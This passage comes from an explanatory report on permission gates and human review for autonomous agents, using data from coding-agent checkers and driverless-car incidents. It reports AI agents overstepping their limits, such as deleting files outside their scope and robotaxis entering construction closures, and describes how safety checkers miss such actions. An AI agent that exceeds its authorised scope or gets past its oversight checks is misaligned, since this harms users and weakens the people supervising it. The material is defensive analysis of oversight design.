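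A general rule also needs clear limits. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested small, fast models that scored each action against rules such as "permanently deletes data". A one-sentence rule leaves open whether moving a file to the trash counts as permanent deletion. Adding examples of what each rule did and didn't cover helped all 23 models catch more violations. The leading low-latency model's detection rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%.

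Interruptions were so common at first because the models checked each action against 23 rules. If each rule has a 1.5% chance of a false alarm and the alarms are independent, 29% of harmless actions will set off at least one. The examples also helped 22 of the 23 models on new scenarios. But all the actions were artificial, and Beno works for a company that builds such a checker.

### Why Anthropic's miss rate is so much lower

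Anthropic took its 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Because someone had noticed each one, they were probably more conspicuous than a typical violation in AmPermBench, where a forbidden target may differ from a permitted one only in who owns it. The benchmark's answer key also enforced limits that users hadn't stated, so when the checker approved deleting a colleague's files, it didn't have the rule that made this wrong.

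The gap in false blocks has a similar explanation. Most of the 10,000 actions in Anthropic's test were presumably routine, whereas the permitted actions in AmPermBench closely resemble forbidden ones. The products had also changed between the two tests. Claude Code's 54% is based on only 24 out-of-scope actions, so it is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 72%.

A checker's miss rate at a particular company will depend on how often users leave limits unstated. For example, a checker that misses 70% of violations of unstated limits and 17% of other violations will miss about 30% overall if a quarter of violations are of unstated limits. Anthropic's figure is the better guide for a developer working alone on a project, while AmPermBench's is better for a team whose members share servers and rarely specify who owns which files.

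### When low stakes excuse a missing permission

Codex's checker separately rates whether the user authorised an action and how much damage the action could do. With the original requests, it rated 74 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as authorised. Stating the scope reduced that number to six.

The checker blocked all 46 actions that it rated as poorly authorised and high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated as poorly authorised and medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its reasons mentioned something like reversibility or small scale.

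A checker should treat the user's explicit limits as final and weigh the stakes only when those limits leave it unclear whether the user would object. If the engineer has said to delete only the team's own files, the agent has no permission to delete anyone else's, even if a backup exists.

Automatic review in the code editor Cursor is also more lenient when less could go wrong. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe the small model that does the review. It can read a script before deciding whether a command may run it.

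According to Cursor, the checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. These figures show that the checker reduced friction, but Cursor gives no miss rate, so they don't show whether it prevented harm.

Cursor's developers also run the same case several times. If the checker allows it six times and blocks it four times, they usually find that the policy is unclear. Claude Code's checker also varied, missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs. A company could ask the user where the limit lies when a checker's answers disagree. This wouldn't catch every gap, since Codex's checker was consistently wrong, missing 78 of 84 actions the first time and 77 the second.

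### Adding a second checker

Models can judge permission well when they have the relevant facts. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight checkers on cases where the action stayed the same and only the evidence about who had authorised it changed. A refund, for example, might be allowed while an employee's delegated authority was active but forbidden after a manager withdrew it. Two of the checkers were right in all 160 cases. The worst, a filter designed to detect harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions.

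Another test used 1,215 requests from public examples of access rules, for which software could work out the right answer. The larger of two Qwen models was right 99.1% of the time, approving one forbidden request and refusing ten permitted ones. The smaller model approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests, even though it was given the same rules. A capable checker is therefore still needed when permissions are stated.

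Requiring a second checker to agree had mixed results. When the larger Qwen model reviewed the smaller one's approvals, it rejected 260 of the 261 wrong ones and only eight requests that were permitted. When GPT-OSS Safeguard reviewed the larger Qwen model's approvals, it rejected the one wrong approval but also 171 permitted requests. Adding GPT-OSS Safeguard would be worthwhile only if one wrong approval did more harm than 171 wrong refusals.

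A checker can also look strict because it often fails to return a decision. When Jing and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen model for a structured explanation, it failed to give a usable decision in about three quarters of cases. The system blocked all of those actions, so it stopped nearly every forbidden action but also most of the permitted ones. Claude Code's apparent improvement with a stronger model had the same cause. A company should therefore count missing answers separately from refusals.

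### Effects that the command doesn't reveal

Even a clear statement of scope doesn't help if the checker can't tell what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out and rebuilds a project. It deletes only temporary files in one project but the source code in another, because a file inside each project defines what the command removes.

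The CAPER system runs each command in an isolated copy of the environment before a model decides whether to allow it. The model receives a short report of what the command changed, which protected files it read, and whether it tried to connect to the internet. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each was paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command. The table shows how the same model performed when given different information.

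| What the model had, besides the conversation and the command | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| A prediction of the command's effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% in auto mode. A model that could only guess at a command's effects prevented harm by blocking most commands, including harmless ones. Observing the effects prevented nearly as much harm as predicting them and blocked almost no harmless commands. The extra step added about half a second to each command the model allowed.

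A system like this might have prevented the September deletions if the isolated copy had included the live files, because the report would have shown thousands of them disappearing. But CAPER can undo only changes inside the copy. It can't recall a message or a payment, so it keeps the copy off the internet, which stops some commands from working properly.

Anthropic has taken a smaller step in the same direction. Its checker now checks whether a project has unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it, and whether code is going to a public or private place. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the revised checker on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

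### Who supplies the scope

If users don't state their limits, a program could try to learn them. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data they would let an assistant share in various situations. They trained a model to predict each person's answers from that person's earlier choices and those of similar people.

The predictions were right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when the model was confident. Accuracy was 66.9% without any earlier choices by the person, and choices from one to four earlier requests raised it by 10.8%. An assistant like this could ask often at first and less as it learned, so friction would decrease as it became less uncertain about the user's wishes.

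An error rate of one in 18 on confident predictions is still high for irreversible actions. The study covered sharing data, not running commands. Participants also often granted too much or too little access, and a model that learns from their choices may repeat these mistakes. A person's past choices can suggest which limits to propose, but the person should confirm those limits before an agent relies on them for anything irreversible.

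Rules that users write themselves may be too vague to help. In Yan's experiment, the group that set standing rules let through 148 overreaching actions. People approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically because a rule allowed them. Those rules covered broad categories of action, whereas the scope statements in the three-product study specified whose files the agent could change and where.

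Writing a limit down also doesn't guarantee that anything enforces it. Developers often put rules for Claude Code in a CLAUDE.md file, which the agent reads as instructions. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 such files and compared their security rules with Claude Code's built-in controls. Only about 4–16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close a match Yan required. A control can block a particular command, such as the one that publishes a software package, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because it can't identify secrets.

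Most written limits depend on a model to interpret them. An engineer can enforce the simplest ones, such as "never delete anything on the live server", through the agent's account permissions, so that the server refuses any delete command whatever the agent or the checker decides. A limit such as "only files from closed projects" needs judgment, and the checker can apply it only if it receives both the rule and a record of which projects are closed.

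## When many agents ask at once

Models can check permissions at any hour, but some questions still need a person. Reviewers who keep up on an ordinary day can fall far behind when one event makes every agent unsure at once. This happened with driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had hundreds of cars on the streets. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its state regulators.

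Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross, then waits for an answer, which normally comes quickly.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12 PM | Some signals went dark, and the cars crossed them without notable trouble |
| About 3 PM | Waymo began to recall some cars because its own buildings were losing power |
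| About 5 PM | Requests rose far above the usual number, and answers slowed down |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspended its service and began parking or recalling the cars |
| Next day | Service resumed, except where the power was still out |

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

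Waymo cautions that the count includes stops with other causes, such as erratic drivers, heavy traffic and ordinary waits behind a stationary vehicle. It also says that confirming whether a car needed help requires an expert review of each stop. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo said in a blog post that December, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That is more than four crossings for every long stop, even if all the stops were at dark signals.

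According to SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that at a hearing in March, a city supervisor showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's responses on its hotline for emergency crews, and city officials said one response took almost an hour.

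SFCTA describes more than 1,500 stalled cars, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. Its count of at least 63 retrievals fits Waymo's percentages. At the hearing, Waymo would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had for each remote worker. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that Waymo had at first also withheld the number of stops, citing trade secrets. The delayed ambulance is therefore better evidence of harm than the 1,593 stops, many of which may not have inconvenienced anyone.

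### How the queue grows

Suppose a company runs 6,000 agents and each asks a question about once every ten hours, so that an average of ten requests arrive each minute. If the agents become unsure independently of one another, 40 requests will almost never arrive in the same minute, so staff who can answer 40 a minute seem to have ample spare capacity.

A blackout removes that independence. All the agents meet the same problem, and 60 requests arrive every minute. The staff still answer 40, so the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 30 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 15 minutes to reach the front (600/40).

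The delay also continues after the surge ends. If after half an hour requests return to ten a minute, the staff can reduce the queue by 30 requests a minute and clear it in another 20 minutes. In a small fleet, the queue stops growing sooner because waiting cars send no new requests, but by then a large share of the cars are standing still.

A company could prevent this queue by employing 50% more staff, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day, or by removing a third of the requests. Average workload is a poor guide to either decision because it gives little indication of how many agents will need help at the same time.

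Waymo introduced its confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and says they worked in smaller outages. But if a fleet doubles in size and keeps the same rule, a city-wide blackout will produce about twice as many requests. The total can become unmanageable even if the rule adds little burden for each car.

Stopped cars can create further requests by blocking other cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some of the robotaxis in images from the blackout were blocking others. Staff may then have to free certain cars before they can move the rest, which is difficult if their software treats each car as a separate case. Smith suggests, while speculating about Waymo, that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. By the time of the hearing, Waymo had adopted a form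 of triage. With triage, a car blocking an ambulance in the example above could go to the front of the queue instead of waiting 15 minutes behind cars that aren't in anyone's way.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, called the blackout an "operational management failure", Fortune reported. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having trouble. The invented numbers show why speed matters. Five minutes into the surge, only 100 requests are waiting, and the delay is two and a half minutes. But Waymo's cars had crossed dark signals for about five hours before the surge. The rise in requests was the better trigger, because suspending service at the first dark signal would have cancelled an afternoon of trips that the cars could apparently handle.

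### What an agent does while it waits

When the deletion agent waits for an answer, the files stay as they were, but a waiting car takes up part of a road, so stopping it has its own risks. A company therefore has to choose what its agents do while they wait, as well as when they ask.

Smith thinks this choice affects how regulators should classify a car. On the industry's scale, a level 4 car can bring itself to safety without a person, whereas a level 3 car may need one to take over. Smith argues that a car belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop while it waits for help, but arguably at level 3 if it pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't. Smith also points out that a power cut can take down wireless networks, leaving a car with no answer. Waymo's requests did reach its staff that day, as the backlog shows, but a fleet can't count on that in every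 emergency.

Moving out of the way can be worse than stopping. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She was injured but survived.

Cruise (2024) commissioned and published a report on the collision by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to take a car out of traffic and into a "minimal risk condition", a safe state in which to end a trip. The car was already in an acceptable place to stop, the outermost lane. But its map had the wrong label for the edge of the lane, so the software calculated that the car still had to move.

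According to Cruise, the software had also classified the impact as a side collision when it was frontal. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* explains that a failure to detect the woman's location also contributed. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without investigating.

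The Cruise car moved without waiting for anyone, so a queue did not cause this failure. According to notes of an interview with one of Cruise's remote operators, the car "was already pulling over to the side". Requiring a person's consent before a car moves after hitting someone might have prevented the dragging, but requiring it at every dark traffic signal would recreate the traffic jams of the blackout.

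Cruise did have a scale that matched a car's behaviour to how much of its driving ability remained after a malfunction:

| Malfunction | What the car was designed to do |
|---|---|
| Harmless fault | Work until the end of the day |
| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, with tighter limits if necessary, then go for repair |
| Fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
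| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually and steer clear of places such as intersections |
| Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in its lane |

This is a sensible way to increase restrictions in stages, but the car's equipment was working just before the collision. The car misinterpreted what had happened, and a scale based on faults doesn't protect against that kind of error.

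A software agent usually has safer ways to wait. While its question about one folder waits in the queue, the deletion agent could work on other folders or compress log files to free some space. The company must also decide what happens if nobody answers. If the agent may delete the folder after ten minutes without a reply, the approval gate will stop working when reviewers are busiest. A reversible step, such as moving the folder to cheap storage, frees the space without relying on an answer.

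### Answering one question for the whole fleet

The requests from Waymo's cars were versions of one question, whether a dark traffic signal had failed or the car's view of it was at fault. If staff know that the whole neighbourhood has lost power, they can answer once and send the answer to every car.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. At the March hearing, a Waymo director said that cars with this information no longer need to contact remote staff at dark signals.

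These changes reduce friction in an unusual environment, but they don't contradict the idea that friction should rise with unfamiliarity, because the flag also makes the car more certain that the signal is out. Under the basic rule for when to ask, the car then has less reason to request confirmation.

If the flag removed half of the 60 requests a minute in the invented example, the staff could answer the remaining 30 without a queue forming.

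If someone marks the wrong area or forgets to remove the flag, every car there receives misleading information. The flag also doesn't cover a fallen cable or a police officer directing traffic at one intersection, so cars still need to be able to ask about those. Waymo's filing gives no test results for the flag or the alert, so it isn't evidence that they would prevent another jam.

California also requires autonomous vehicle companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can order a company to direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. These rules put emergency crews ahead of the ordinary queue, if the company can still reach its cars and the cars aren't boxed in.

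San Diego's public transport agency protested against Waymo's expansion, citing the blackout and the risk that stalled cars would block buses and trolleys. California Public Utilities Commission staff ruled that the objection was outside the scope of their permit review (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). They had asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions, and they approved the expansion in August after receiving them. Their task was to decide whether the company's passenger safety plan met the rules, not to test whether its staff could handle another surge.

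### A threshold that responds to the queue

Agents will still be uncertain about some things after a company has shared everything it knows. Reviewers then have to choose which requests to spend time on, and a fixed threshold for asking is a poor way to choose.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied this problem on social networks. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts for each reviewer. A program has to decide whether to keep each post and whether to send it to a person. Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post for review only if

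*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*

Here *r* is the expected harm per hour if nobody corrects the program's decision, *ℓ* is the number of hours people will see the post, *Q* is the number of similar posts already waiting, and *β* is the weight given to the harm. Suppose *β* is 0.1 and a post has an expected harm of 0.5 an hour for 100 hours. The left side is 5, so the program sends the post to a reviewer if no more than five similar posts are waiting. If the expected harm were only 0.1 an hour, the program would send it only if no more than one were waiting.

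In a simulation, the number of reviewers regularly dropped from nine to two, and posts arrived faster than even nine people could review them. The rule stayed close to an ideal benchmark, while five rules that ignored the queue did much worse. One of those five adjusted to the known arrival rates and staffing, so planning for expected demand did not make up for ignoring how many posts were actually waiting.

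Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive a threshold for a language model that can pass questions to experts. The model should ask when its probability of being right, *p*, satisfies

*p* < 1 − *M*(*b*)/*e*

where *e* is the cost of an error and *M*(*b*) is the full cost of asking when *b* requests are already waiting. This is the basic rule of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju with a cost of asking that changes. It includes the expert's time and the extra delay, both for this request and for later ones.

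In their main experiments, an error cost 1, a review cost 0.25, and each request cost 0.03 for every round it spent waiting. The experts finished a review in 35% of rounds. If no more requests follow, these settings give the following thresholds:

| Requests already waiting | Average wait for a new request, in rounds | Ask if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 69% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 52% |
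| 4 | 13.3 | 35% |
| 6 | 19.0 | 18% |

For instance, with four requests waiting, the cost of delay is 13.3 × 0.03 = 0.40, which brings the total cost of asking to 0.65 and the threshold to 35%. The threshold is even lower when more requests are on the way, because each new request also delays those behind it. Under a quota, agents hand over a fixed share of decisions however long the queue is.

The model also has to learn how accurate it is, and it learns only from the questions it asks. If it becomes too confident and stops asking, nobody will correct it. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it assume the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, so it asks more at first but still takes account of the queue.

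This mattered most when the model's apparent confidence was misleading. On medical exam questions, one model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 of its attempts agreed. A method that treated the share of matching answers as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the paper's method. On mathematics questions, where agreement was a better guide, it did about as well as the standard version of the paper's method.

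Lowering the threshold in a crisis is reasonable only if the errors it allows are tolerable. If a queue made each question ten times as burdensome, the earlier 99.99% threshold for deleting the only customer records would fall only to 99.9%, so the agent should still ask and wait. When errors would do little harm, the same queue can justify acting on a guess.

Neither model fully represents a blackout. Saketos and colleagues assume that the mix of questions and the accuracy at each level of confidence stay the same, but a shock can change both. Lykouris and Weng allow arrivals and staffing to fluctuate but assume that the risk of each type of post stays the same. Both models assume that reviewers are always right, even though people's attention can decline as they answer more requests. Both also assume that questions in the queue don't interfere with one another, whereas cars at an intersection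 can block each other.

### Cars that drove on when they should have stopped

Less than a year after Waymo's cars had stopped too often, they had the opposite problem. On 5 November 2026, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

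On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reported that the restriction covers both commercial service and driverless testing. It will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

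Waymo responded by pausing freeway driving throughout the United States. It had offered freeway trips in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo had already tried a similar pause. In May, it took its cars off freeways because its software needed to improve in construction zones, SFist (2026) reported. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reported that a recall in June kept nearly 4,000 cars off them. By November, the cars were back on freeways and driving into construction zones again. A pause keeps cars away from a hazard temporarily but doesn't improve their ability to recognise it.

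Agents can make the same mistake together, as the three cars in one closure show. Cars that run the same software can share a blind spot, so a mistake by one makes the same mistake by the others much more likely. By contrast, if three independent drivers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering a closure by mistake, the chance that all three would do so would be one in a billion.

More reviewers would not help a car that fails to notice a closure, because it would never ask. If a car notices the closure but drives on, the confidence it needs to proceed without stopping or asking is set too low. Raising that threshold everywhere might prevent such errors, but it would also bring back unnecessary requests at dark signals. Waymo could instead give its cars current information about closures and require them to stop or turn away at one, however confident they are. If one car still drove in, an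 immediate alert could keep the rest of the fleet off that stretch of road.
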